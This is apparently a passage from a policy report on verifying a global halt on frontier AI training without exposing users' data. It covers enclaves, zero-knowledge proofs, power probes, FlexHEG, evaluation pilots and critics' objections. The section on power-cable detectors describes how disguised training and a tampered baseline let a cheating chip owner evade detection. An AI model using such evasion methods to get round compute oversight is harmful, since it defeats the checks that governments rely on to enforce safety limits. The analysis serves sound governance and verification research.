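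| Zero-knowledge proof | That a stated calculation gives a stated result | The mathematics and the proof software | Far more computation than the original job |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | The taps and the chips that analyse the recordings | New devices, and redesigned equipment for the strongest version |
| Power sensors | Roughly how much computing took place, and when | The sensors and the method for converting power into operations | Up to one sensor per chip |
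| FlexHEG | Whether a chip followed the agreed rules | An extra processor, its enclosure and the people who set the rules | Extra hardware for every chip, and oversight of factories |

Confidential computing hides data from a machine's operator while the machine processes it. Cloud customers already use it to protect their data from the cloud company. In a halt, the owner and the verifier would each supply encrypted data and agree on the only program that could decrypt it. Both could read the program beforehand to check that it would not leak anything. The chip would then run the program and sign the result.

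Even a "pass" or "fail" result can reveal private information, because a test could check whether a particular person's name appears in the data. Three hundred such results fit into 38 bytes, but each could concern a different person. An owner who read the tests in advance could object to such checks, but would also find it easier to cheat. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreed program could instead limit what the tests can do, for example by letting them run a model but not read its individual weights.

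The protection depends on the chip's security. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, confidential computing probably could not withstand every attack a state might attempt. Baker and colleagues calculate that governments would pay $120 billion if they had to replace four million H100s at $30,000 each.

A zero-knowledge proof does not require the verifier to trust the owner's chips. In a common illustration, Anna has a red ball and a green ball and wants to convince a colour-blind friend that the colours differ without telling him which is red. He hides the balls behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the friend can be confident that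 the colours differ, but he still does not know which ball is red.

To prove what a program computed, the owner turns every step of it into equations, commits to the values in them, and answers random mathematical challenges that would almost certainly expose a wrong value. An inspector could then confirm that the owner had trained a model with permitted code, while learning nothing else about the training data.

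Producing the proof has typically taken thousands of times as much computation as the original calculation, or more. Even at 1,000 times, proving a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 10^27 operations, roughly what Fithian's estimate implies for training GPT-6 Astra. These proofs are better suited to small calculations, such as showing that the numbers in several confidential chip registers add up to less than a limit. A proof also covers only the calculation the chips' owner chooses to prove, so it cannot show that they did nothing else.

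Network taps are separate devices that record a sample of the data passing between servers. Trusted chips then check whether the sample fits the work the owner declared. At 100 gigabytes per second, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a sample. Traffic between individual chips is about ten times faster, and Baker and colleagues say tapping it would mean redesigning some of the most advanced equipment in the data centre. Nobody yet has a complete method for working out from the recordings what a cluster was doing.

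A tap would also record users' data. The owner would have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the decryption key with the trusted chips, so users' privacy would depend on keeping the recordings in a secure place.

Power sensors are much better for privacy because an electricity meter cannot record users' questions, but they provide much weaker evidence. Depending on the job, a chip may run at less than 1% to about 90% of its maximum speed, so its power consumption is only a rough guide to how many operations it performed. Even detailed power readings cannot yet reliably show what kind of work a data centre is doing, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues.

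If a power-based estimate for 100,000 H100s were 5% too low, the 5,000 uncounted chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 56 hours. Power readings could help expose a huge secret project, but they are too imprecise to enforce MIRI's limit by themselves.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would add a "guarantee processor" to the AI chip and protect the hardware with a secure enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains how rival governments might use FlexHEG. The guarantee processor could report what the AI chip had done and stop it from breaking the rules. During a halt, it might end a training run that reached the limit.

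Governments would first have to trust the guarantee processor. They could review an existing design, create a new one together, or fit two processors, one from each side. With two, the device could lock if their outputs did not match, so a secret flaw in one processor would not be enough to defeat it. Aarne and Petrie suggest, as an example rather than a measurement, that this duplication might raise overhead from 5% to 10%. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates of the cost of building verification into hardware range from tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

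FlexHEG's flexibility could harm privacy. To enforce detailed rules, the guarantee processor would need access to much of what the AI chip was doing, and governments that wanted more information could rewrite the rules about what the processor reports. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring several approvers to agree to every change. That would protect users only if at least one approver was willing to object.

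### Six layers of checks

Since all these methods have gaps, Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification:

1. Security features built into AI chips
2. Network taps
3. Power meters and other physical sensors, combined with reruns
4. Whistleblower programmes
5. Interviews with staff
6. Spying by national intelligence agencies

A complete layer must show that the owner did the declared work, that the work was legal, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that no large collections of undeclared chips exist. A cheater can get past a layer by defeating any one of these checks, but would still face the other five layers.

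The layers can also reinforce each other. Anyone who tampered with the chips would probably need help from engineers or technicians, who might report it. Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies send relevant staff on regular visits to a building that the verifier controls. If every visit were the same length, an employer could not tell from the timing who had reported something.

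Only the first three layers depend on technology that can hide users' data. Interviewers could stick to an agreed list of questions, but an intelligence agency that intercepts messages to find a secret data centre is conducting surveillance in the ordinary sense. The technical layers help somewhat with undeclared chips. Factories could make chips that stop working properly without a regular licence, and inspectors could track new chips after they leave the factory. Chips that people already own would be harder to trace, so governments would probably still rely on informants and spies.

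Baker and colleagues also designed the six layers for projects well above MIRI's limit, which use thousands of advanced chips over several months. Two thousand H100s running for 90 days would perform about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 15 times the draft's limit. For small-scale uses of powerful models, they think only the on-chip features and network taps might work. If the same is true of small training runs, a halt at MIRI's limit would depend mostly on those two layers.

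### A data centre that neither side controls

Harack and colleagues assume a more difficult situation, in which developers can train large models across many small data centres, algorithms may improve quickly, and an agreement may have to cover secret military work. Their proposal relies on a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and guard together. The centre would run the compliance tests without giving either side access to the data inside.

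Ordinary data centres would produce commitments as they worked, which they could do with confidential computing on the AI chips or with new network equipment that recorded hashes of all the traffic. The network equipment would also work with older chips that the verifier did not trust. Owners would later send their encrypted records to the neutral data centre, which would compare them with the commitments and run the verifier's tests. Using both kinds of commitment would give some protection if one proved to have a flaw.

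In one variation, the hardware would lock a newly trained model with two keys, one from the owner and one from the verifier. The owner could not use the model until it had passed the tests and the verifier had handed over its key. This would stop a company from using a forbidden model before anyone had checked it, but it would also let the verifier delay a legal one. Harack and colleagues see the delay as useful pressure on owners to cooperate, though a country with no say in how the verifier was run might be less willing to accept it.

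The neutral data centre would be trustworthy because each side would watch for attempts by the other to steal data. This would offer less protection to a company from a third country if the United States and China agreed to read its data together. The company would then have to hope that the equipment made this impossible. The data centre would also be an obvious target for hackers, because it would process secrets from many companies and governments.

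### What would stay private

Inspectors can rerun a conversation with a chatbot only if someone has kept a copy. Even if a halt limits only training, a chip owner who claims that the chips were answering requests may have to prove it. Some AI companies let customers choose not to have any of their data stored, and a rerunning scheme could conflict with that promise.

Baker and colleagues suggest storing only a sample of exchanges. The data centre would send the verifier a hash of each exchange, and the verifier would choose some hashes without knowing what the exchanges contained. The data centre would then keep only the matching exchanges, perhaps for a few days. Large customers could store their own records, and small ones might be exempt. Storage would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running a model, so the main drawback would be reduced privacy, since companies would have to keep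 some conversations they would otherwise have deleted.

Inspectors would receive other information by design. A chip register lists where the chips are. Harack and colleagues also describe a location check that times a chip's reply to a signal. Because nothing travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Records of power use and chip-hours show how much computing the chips did and when.

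These totals reveal almost nothing about any one of a chatbot's millions of users, but they reveal much more about a customer who rents a whole cluster. For example, a rival that saw a sudden increase in an army's computing might infer that the army was preparing an operation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts about location and capacity could give away strategic secrets.

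"Reveals nothing about users" can therefore mean only that inspectors cannot read people's requests, the model's replies or the training data. This requires secure hardware and tests that return only what both sides agreed. Inspectors may still learn where and when the computing took place and how much there was. The company running the service may also be able to read everything, unless it uses confidential computing to block its own access.

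## How much of that can be done today?

Researchers have tested several of these methods on single chips, but the published tests don't come close to covering a data centre full of chips whose owner is trying to cheat.

### Confidential tests of AI models

Evaluators want to keep their test questions secret, because a developer who has seen them could train a model on the answers. Developers want to keep their weights secret, so normally one side has to trust the other. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) to see whether confidential computing could remove the need for that trust.

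Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the procedure in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Each side first shared a fake version of its asset so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real assets. Both sides read and approved the code. They then encrypted the real model and questions and sent them to a secure enclave, the protected area of a confidential-computing chip. The enclave ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

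Google DeepMind (2026) announced a more ambitious pilot in August, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. The evaluators were AVERI, a non-profit that audits AI, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, standing in for Anthropic's own models | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Test questions | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Unpublished questions from the benchmark maker MLCommons and from the Singapore institute |
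| Hidden from the evaluator | The weights | The weights and some of the code |
| Hidden from the developer | The questions | The questions and the model's answers |
| Hardware | Nvidia H100 on Microsoft's cloud | One Nvidia H100 on Google's cloud |

The 2024 pilot protected nothing secret, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot therefore missed its main goal. The evaluator could also see the model's full design, which a company would normally want to hide. The pilot did measure how long the procedure took, which was 28 minutes with everyone on one call. The computers needed only 71 seconds of that to transfer the files, run the test and return the results, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

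The 2026 pilot used real secrets, which exposed a new problem. The code that runs a commercial model is valuable, so Google did not want to show all of it to the evaluators. But an evaluator who cannot read the code cannot tell whether it copies the questions and sends them to Google. Trask and his co-authors' solution is to let the developer hide parts of the code as long as the software confirms that those parts use only approved mathematical functions, none of which can send data anywhere.

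Google's code used too many functions of its own for this to work, and rewriting them would have taken too much engineering for the project. AVERI therefore accepted some code that it could neither read nor check in this way. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. An evaluator had to trust Google as the developer, the cloud owner and part of the verification process. That may be tolerable when the secret is a set of test questions, but it would be much less so if Google were suspected of breaking a treaty.

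Both teams put the enclave's overhead at under 5%, though the 2026 figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not the pilot. The figure may be right for one chip, but the largest models need many chips that constantly exchange data. The 2024 team warned that the timing of those exchanges could leak information about a model, and the 2026 team lists clusters as its next step. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed an agreement with OpenMined to research such tests, according to NIST's *Announcement*.

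In both pilots, the developer volunteered a model and the evaluator tested it. Inspectors enforcing a halt on training would also have to find out whether the developer had trained a different model without disclosing it, a check that neither pilot included.

### Detecting training from a power cable

Two prototypes from 2026 are relevant to that problem. Both measure the electric current that flows into a single Nvidia H200, a newer version of the H100. A training step, unlike inference, ends with an update, in which the chip writes new values for the weights. Memory speed limits how fast the chip can do this, so the current drops briefly.

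In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cable and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their program distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even on models that were new to it.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to fool the program in four ways. It caught at least 99% of the training disguised by three of the methods, even without prior examples of the method. The fourth method retrained only a small set of added weights and separated the updates with long stretches of ordinary inference. Detection fell to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, but recovered to at least 98% when they added a rule to detect the brief drop in current. The disguises also slowed the cheater's training by 28% to 69%.

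The probe's main advantage is that the inspector owns it. Chips already report their own power use, but software controlled by the chip's owner reads the figures and could replay old ones while the chip did something else. But somebody has to install and guard the probe, which Gargiulo and Kulp expect would require physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Kimpson recorded the chip's supply current during permitted work, and a program then flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, typically within three seconds, and raised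 one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These results are impressive, but a dishonest owner could tamper with the baseline recordings used to set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of these recordings, the program completely missed one of the disguised training runs. It still caught undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with that would have thought it was working. Inspectors would need to be very sure what the chip was doing while they recorded the baseline.

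Scale is another problem. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is excellent for one chip, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The true number could be much lower or higher, because a single alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips that raised them together, as the chips in a large training run would. However, Kimpson's test model had only 168 million weights, and he did not test the detector against an owner who kept adjusting the disguise to beat it.

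A single meter for a whole data centre would be far easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a detector for such a meter, but tests it on power readings generated by a mathematical model, and readings from real data centres may be messier.

Harack and colleagues reported in 2025 that even detailed power readings could not reliably show what kind of work a data centre was doing. That is no longer true for a single chip in a laboratory. The improvement also makes power sensors slightly less reassuring for privacy. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used physical signals from chips to recover models' weights, and even text typed by users. Inspectors could reduce this risk by measuring less often, since the detector worked nearly as well with 1/256 of the readings. Nobody has yet shown how much private information these less frequent readings would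 still contain.

### Location checks and mathematical proofs

The other remote methods are less advanced. Location checks time a chip's replies to several servers, and MIRI says manufacturers could build them into new chips or add them to old ones. For a halt, the chip's security matters more than the precision of the timing, and MIRI warns that current chips are not secure enough to stop a well-funded attacker from extracting the private key and using it to fake a location.

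Zero-knowledge proofs remain far too slow for routine use. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, says that proving which model produced an answer slows inference by several orders of magnitude. At a thousandfold slowdown, an answer that normally takes five seconds would take more than 80 minutes.

### When the owner is the suspect

When a company rents confidential computing from a cloud provider, the likely attacker is a hacker or a dishonest employee, and the provider can use locked cages and cameras to keep employees away from the chips. During a halt, a suspected violator might own the building, control the cages and cameras, and have a government's help. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that defeated commercial confidential-computing hardware.

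According to Trask, Messing and their co-authors, an enclave also protects a user only as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude. A bank that rents chips can reasonably assume they won't, but China would have much less reason to assume this about an American cloud provider and an American chip designer, which both answer to the same government. Someone with access to the manufacturer's keys could sign a false report without having the chip.

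An owner who broke into the enclave might be able to read users' conversations as well as cheat on the treaty.

Gloria Z nevertheless thinks this hardware could become the basis for private monitoring. She wrote her analysis during a fellowship at MIRI, which does not necessarily share her views. She starts by noting that Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use enclaves, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs), for some AI services so that the companies cannot see users' messages. Before a user's app sends anything, it asks the server for an attestation. An inspector could ask for one too, without seeing any messages.

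The approved software could also record how much computation each job used and add the total to a log that nobody could secretly change. On this view, privacy and verification need much the same technology, and companies will pay to develop it because customers want privacy.

The argument has a large gap, which Gloria Z points out herself. An attestation covers one program, but the owner could run a second on the same machine without reporting it. She imagines a data centre with 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second. If the owner secretly used 1% of that capacity, the hidden work would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than four months, even though every report the inspectors received was accurate.

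She sorts the remaining problems by difficulty. Software bugs and incomplete attestations have known solutions. An attestation is incomplete if the owner can change a setting that affects what the program does without changing the hash. The security firm Trail of Bits stressed this weakness when it audited WhatsApp's system. Chip designs that anyone can inspect would take more effort, but some already exist, including one in Chromebook laptops. She sees no settled way to account for all of a data centre's computing, or to deal with the need to trust the few companies that issue the chips' keys.

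Her hope that the market will help is plausible for ordinary security but less so for a halt because, as she acknowledges, a company gains little from making a product strong enough to resist a government. Customers would probably not pay extra for that, so states that wanted a halt would have to fund the hardest part themselves.

### How long the rest might take

A 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers gives the most specific forecast. As Scher and colleagues summarise it, chip mechanisms good enough for a halt would take two to five years to develop, while less secure versions might be available within months. The longer estimate assumes the opponent is a capable state that may secretly try to break the mechanism but would suffer badly if caught.

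In November 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that they were "not aware of significant progress" since that report, so they assumed development would take another two to five years from then. After that, the mechanisms would still have to be put into the world's chips. Aarne and his co-authors thought producing new chips might take four years. Scher and colleagues hope that modifying existing chips would take one or two years, if governments already knew where the chips were.

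| | Modify existing chips | Make new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 2–5 years | 2–5 years |
| Installation | 1–2 years | 4 years |
| Total, if one follows the other | 3–7 years | 6–9 years |
| Ready, counting from November 2025 | Late 2028 to late 2032 | Late 2031 to late 2034 |

These dates are rough. The development estimate rests on one report, and a government that treated the work as urgent could probably move faster. Powerful AI might help engineers find and fix security flaws, though it would help attackers find them too.

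In 2025, Baker and colleagues came to a compatible conclusion, though they gave no date. They expect that cheats could get around both the built-in chip features and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner because they need little new technology.

The prototypes of 2026 are progress, but mostly on a different problem. Current probes are useful because they do not depend on the chip's security, and the confidential tests assumed that the chip was secure. Neither makes the chip better at resisting its owner, which is the problem the estimate of two to five years covers, so they do not justify shortening that estimate by a year.

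### Starting before the technology is ready

A halt that began tomorrow would therefore depend on inspectors working on site. Scher and colleagues propose to give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips at first, and to keep chips switched off if nobody can make them safe to use. They think gathering chips in declared facilities is currently the only feasible option short of destroying them. As the chips improved, inspectors could allow more uses and make fewer visits.

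Advocates answer the surveillance objection by describing a mature system in which machines do most of the checking and reveal very little, but the first version of the halt would be more intrusive and could last for most of a decade. Delaying the halt until the mature system is ready would cause other problems. More chips would spread around the world, and governments might build secret data centres that do not exist today. The largest cluster that inspectors could safely ignore would also keep shrinking, perhaps to less than one H100 within three years. By the time private verification for data centres was ready, inspectors might also need to check computers elsewhere.

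MIRI proposes starting early and improving the technology during the halt. That is reasonable if superintelligence is close. Someone who thinks it is decades away would have good reason to ask governments to develop the privacy-preserving methods first.

In the early version, inspectors could count chips, check cables and watch the doors without reading anyone's conversations. Switching a chip off also exposes no data, although its users lose the service. The privacy risk arises when inspectors have to decide whether a running chip is doing what its owner claims. Without a better tool, they might demand the owner's records, which could include users' data.

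Probes that measure electrical current could be most useful here. Their main drawback is that they require inspectors on site, but inspectors would already be there during the first years of a halt. If the laboratory results held up in real data centres, an inspector could often check a chip from its power cable without asking for the records. Inspectors could do this before secure chips are available, though they would need probes that the owner could not tamper with.

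### Why inference is harder to check

Inspectors can often check a training limit from the outside because it restricts quantity, but rules about inference usually restrict content. Kimpson's detector would put a chip that helps someone write malware in the same permitted category as one that helps someone write a wedding speech, because both are generating text. Telling them apart requires examining the request or the answer. A conversation can also take only seconds on a few chips, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run it somewhere else. MIRI says that monitoring every copy of a deployed model would be difficult, but might be possible if companies kept the weights in a few data centres and protected them from theft. That is no longer an option for models whose weights are already public.

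Inference can also hide training. In reinforcement learning, a common way to improve a model, the model attempts many problems and the developer then adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that worked. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference. So even when a developer isn't hiding anything, reinforcement learning looks a little like the disguise that gave Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble, in which updates are scattered among long stretches of inference. Neither they nor Kimpson list reinforcement learning among the kinds of training they recorded.

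One way to avoid reading requests is to approve models instead. Evaluators could test a model confidentially, as they did with Gemini, and inspectors could then use attestation to check that a data centre ran only that model. This works if the model is safe whatever people ask it. That is a demanding condition, and MIRI says AI abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' capacity to test them.

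For models that are safe for most requests but not all, Gloria Z suggests putting a filter inside the enclave. It would examine every message and pass suspicious ones to a second private system, which would decide what to do. For most users this is much better than having an inspector read their chats, but a machine would still read everyone's messages, and it would make mistakes. Suppose a service handled a billion messages a day and the filter wrongly flagged one in a thousand. The second system would have to judge a million innocent messages every day, and any it referred to a person would no longer be private.

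More capable models make such checks harder to avoid, because a limit on new training does not stop anyone from running a dangerous model that already exists. Scher and colleagues warn that a model able to do AI research could discover more efficient training methods, which would make up for the limits on hardware. Inspectors would then want to know whether anyone was using a model for that purpose, and they could not tell unless someone read the questions people asked it.

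Scher and colleagues also see the gains from spending more computation on each answer as an early sign that progress may depend less on large training runs in the future. If it does, a limit on training would control a shrinking share of what AI can do, and governments would have a stronger reason to limit how much computation people may use on a single problem. Inspectors could check such a limit without reading the answers, but they would have to link separate requests from the same project, which would require tracking who made them.

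## Do civil-liberties critics accept privacy-preserving verification?

Few civil-liberties critics have addressed whether hardware that hides users' data would make a halt acceptable. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum and distrusts concentrated power, comes closest to saying it would. Others object to the restrictions themselves, so better privacy would probably not win them over. The large digital-rights groups have no well-known position on verifying a halt, but many of them opposed Apple's 2021 proposal for a photo scanner that used cryptography to protect privacy.

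### A switch that reports nothing

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, argues for technology that helps people defend themselves without giving more power to a central authority. He discusses the same vignette of compulsory monitoring devices that Barnett quotes, and warns that "the center is often itself the source of risk". One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne.

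To make AI safer, Buterin would start with liability, so that people and companies would pay for the damage their systems caused. If he became convinced that this was too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. One version would work like this:

1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware, but leave consumer devices alone.
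2. Every week, three international bodies each publish a signature. At least one of them must have no military ties.
3. The hardware stops running if it does not receive all three signatures.
4. All machines use the same signatures, so the three bodies cannot keep one machine running without keeping the rest running too.

This would reveal almost nothing about users, because the machines receive signatures but don't have to send reports back. Random inspections could confirm that owners had not tampered with the hardware. Buterin also thinks that having to go online every week would be annoying enough to discourage governments from extending the scheme to laptops.

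He likes the all-or-nothing design because a shared signature would make exemptions hard to arrange. He expects ordinary safety laws to exempt armies and the companies that work closely with them, and he considers armies the most likely source of a catastrophe. The design would also treat countries equally, which he prefers to a plan in which the United States wins the race and then forces limits on China.

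So Buterin would accept control over chips, but only for a short emergency and only for industrial hardware. He calls the scheme a temporary stopgap, since a laptop may be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today. The efficiency estimate that MIRI uses suggests an even shorter life. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, better algorithms would make up for a 90% cut in about two years and a 99% cut in about four. (Progress would probably slow if researchers had fewer chips for experiments.)

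Buterin's switch is too crude for the halt MIRI wants because it cannot distinguish training from inference. It would shut down chatbots and medical software along with forbidden training runs. People might put up with that for a year, but a halt that lasted decades would have to let them keep using existing models. Someone would then need to know which machines were training, so the monitoring would return. Buterin mentions hardware registers and location checks as existing ideas for a pause, but his own scheme does not address what inspectors should learn about a chip's work.

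Buterin has kept to this position. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large data centres in December 2025, Buterin replied that a "pause button" for a future emergency would be better than slowing AI down now, according to Asianet Newsable's *Vitalik Buterin pushes back on Bernie Sanders call*.

### Critics who object to the restrictions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. A halt goes further than most such policies because it also stops the leading developers, but it would use many of the same tools, including licences and export controls.

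Their practical objection resembles Barnett's: as training gets cheaper, governments would need "increasingly draconian measures" to keep the restrictions working.

They also object on principle. They think a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They put forecasts of AI catastrophe in this category because there are no similar past events or precise models to base them on, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Even perfectly private hardware would not answer this objection, because it would still enforce a restriction they consider unjustified.

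The pair's later paper, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), argues that a policy needs stronger justification if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic processes. MIRI's draft clearly does the first two. Whether it does the third depends on how countries adopt it. A treaty that legislatures debated and ratified would be more accountable than an emergency order, although officials could change its training limits afterwards.

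Narayanan and Kapoor ask advocates of extraordinary measures to specify where they would stop. Would they restrict models with public weights, require approval for every release, or control researchers' movements between countries? MIRI's draft is, to its credit, unusually specific about its limits, but some details would confirm the critics' fears because developers would need approval for fairly small training runs and officials could track where certain researchers worked.

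Some of their other arguments apply better to export controls than to a worldwide halt. They say restrictions delay rivals only briefly, because rivals can match the leading models within months. But if everyone stopped training, there would be no new leading model to match. They also say AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Advanced chips are currently such a bottleneck, though a weaker one because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

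The pair would rather spend money on resilience, such as finding software flaws in hospitals and power grids, or screening orders for synthetic DNA. They concede that to someone who expects superintelligence, nonproliferation looks like an appealing policy and "possibly even a necessary" one. Their main disagreement with MIRI is therefore about where AI is heading. Neither essay discusses attestation or cryptographic verification, so the evidence is indirect, but it clearly suggests they would reject privacy-preserving verification.

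It is less clear whether two other prominent critics would accept privacy-preserving verification. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in 2023 that global control of AI would require far-reaching surveillance, but he did so before MIRI published its draft. Dean Ball argued against a ban on superintelligence in Shapira's recorded debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, and the 80,000 Hours podcast introduced him as very sceptical of most proposals for governing AI. Someone can oppose a ban for many reasons, so neither fact shows whether privacy-preserving verification would change his mind.

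### Apple's photo scanner

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to its iCloud service. Apple designed the system so that it would learn nothing about anyone's other photos:

1. Child-protection organisations supplied hashes of known abuse images. These hashes were based on what an image looked like, so a resized copy would still match.
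2. The phone calculated a hash of each photo and compared it with an encrypted list. The cryptography hid the result from the phone's owner.
3. The phone uploaded the result in an encrypted voucher. Apple could open the vouchers for matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches.
4. An Apple employee would then check the matching images and report the account if they showed abuse.

Apple estimated that it would wrongly flag fewer than one in a trillion accounts each year. To stop a government from secretly adding other pictures, Apple would use only hashes that organisations in at least two countries had supplied.

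More than 90 civil-society groups signed an open letter asking Apple to abandon the plan. They predicted that governments would press the company to search for other material, such as political images they disliked. Apple promised to refuse, but its promise would not override a law, and a government that wanted to search for something else would only need to change the list.

Researchers soon found flaws, including harmless images that produced the same hash as unrelated ones. Better engineering might have fixed those flaws but would not have addressed the groups' main objection. Apple postponed the scanner in September 2021 and dropped it the following year. In 2023 Apple itself argued, in a letter to a child-safety group, that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

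The comparison with a halt is imperfect because Apple's scanner would have examined private photos on people's own phones, whereas a check on training mostly measures how much computation a data centre performed. Gloria Z's filter for dangerous inference is a much closer match, since it would examine every message. Rights groups that opposed Apple's scanner would very likely oppose that filter too, even if it never showed an innocent message to a human.

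Gloria Z shares some of the critics' concern. She counts the erosion of personal privacy among the worst ways AI governance could fail, and criticises the idea that people must give up private AI products as a "freedom tax". She hopes governments could require every request to pass through approved software without collecting the requests. Apple made a similar distinction between checking photos and collecting them, but civil-liberties groups still objected.

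### The dispute over tracking chips

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. Its requirements are much simpler than those of a halt. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), companies could comply through inspections, sworn statements, or chips that signal their location when they connect to a network. The Act would not let anyone switch off a smuggled chip.

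China reacted badly even to American calls for chip tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator cited them when it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that chips should have neither back doors nor kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them.

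In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

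By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law. Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century. The Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached a prohibited user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

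Nvidia has since voluntarily moved towards tracking its chips. It announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in avoiding these rules, so its objections are weak evidence of what civil-liberties groups would accept. The dispute is better evidence of how quickly demands can grow. Before the Act had passed, Foster was planning a stricter bill for 2027, under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and have to verify it before connecting. Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate Chinese companies' use of rented chips in other countries. Enforcing that would probably require cloud companies to identify their customers.

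Congress would have to approve each of these extensions, so nobody could add them secretly. But lawmakers were already moving from asking where a chip is to asking who uses it and whether it may run.

### If attestation worked perfectly

Suppose engineers solved every technical problem, so that nobody could fake an attestation, each attestation covered everything the chip did, and inspectors learned only whether the owner had followed the rules. A training limit would then not expose anyone's conversations to inspectors, at least while dangerous training still needed large clusters. That would remove the most frightening part of the surveillance objection.

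What remains depends on who controls the chips and on what happens away from them. On these points the schemes differ a good deal:

| Scheme | What leaves the device | Can it target one owner? | Who controls the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's scanner | An encrypted voucher for each photo | Yes, after about 30 matches | Apple, using lists from outside organisations |
| Chip Security Act | A location, in the version that uses signals | Yes, but it cannot disable a chip | The US government |
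| MIRI's draft with perfect attestation | A report on whether the owner complied | Yes | A council led by the United States and China |
| Buterin's switch | Nothing | No | Three international bodies |

### Changing the rules

Attestation gives people a protection that Apple's scanner lacked. Apple's users could not read the encrypted list, so they had to trust others about what was on it. If inspectors published the software that a chip had to run, any change to the rules would change the software's hash, and outsiders would notice.

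If a chip needed the approved software to keep working, an owner who noticed a new rule in an update would still have to accept the update or lose the use of the chip.

Advocates can reply that good design would rule out the worst changes. A chip that can only run inference needs no adjustable rule about training, and Buterin's switch has no setting for what a user may say. A treaty could also let officials lower the training limit but require every member's legislature to approve any rule about the content of people's requests.

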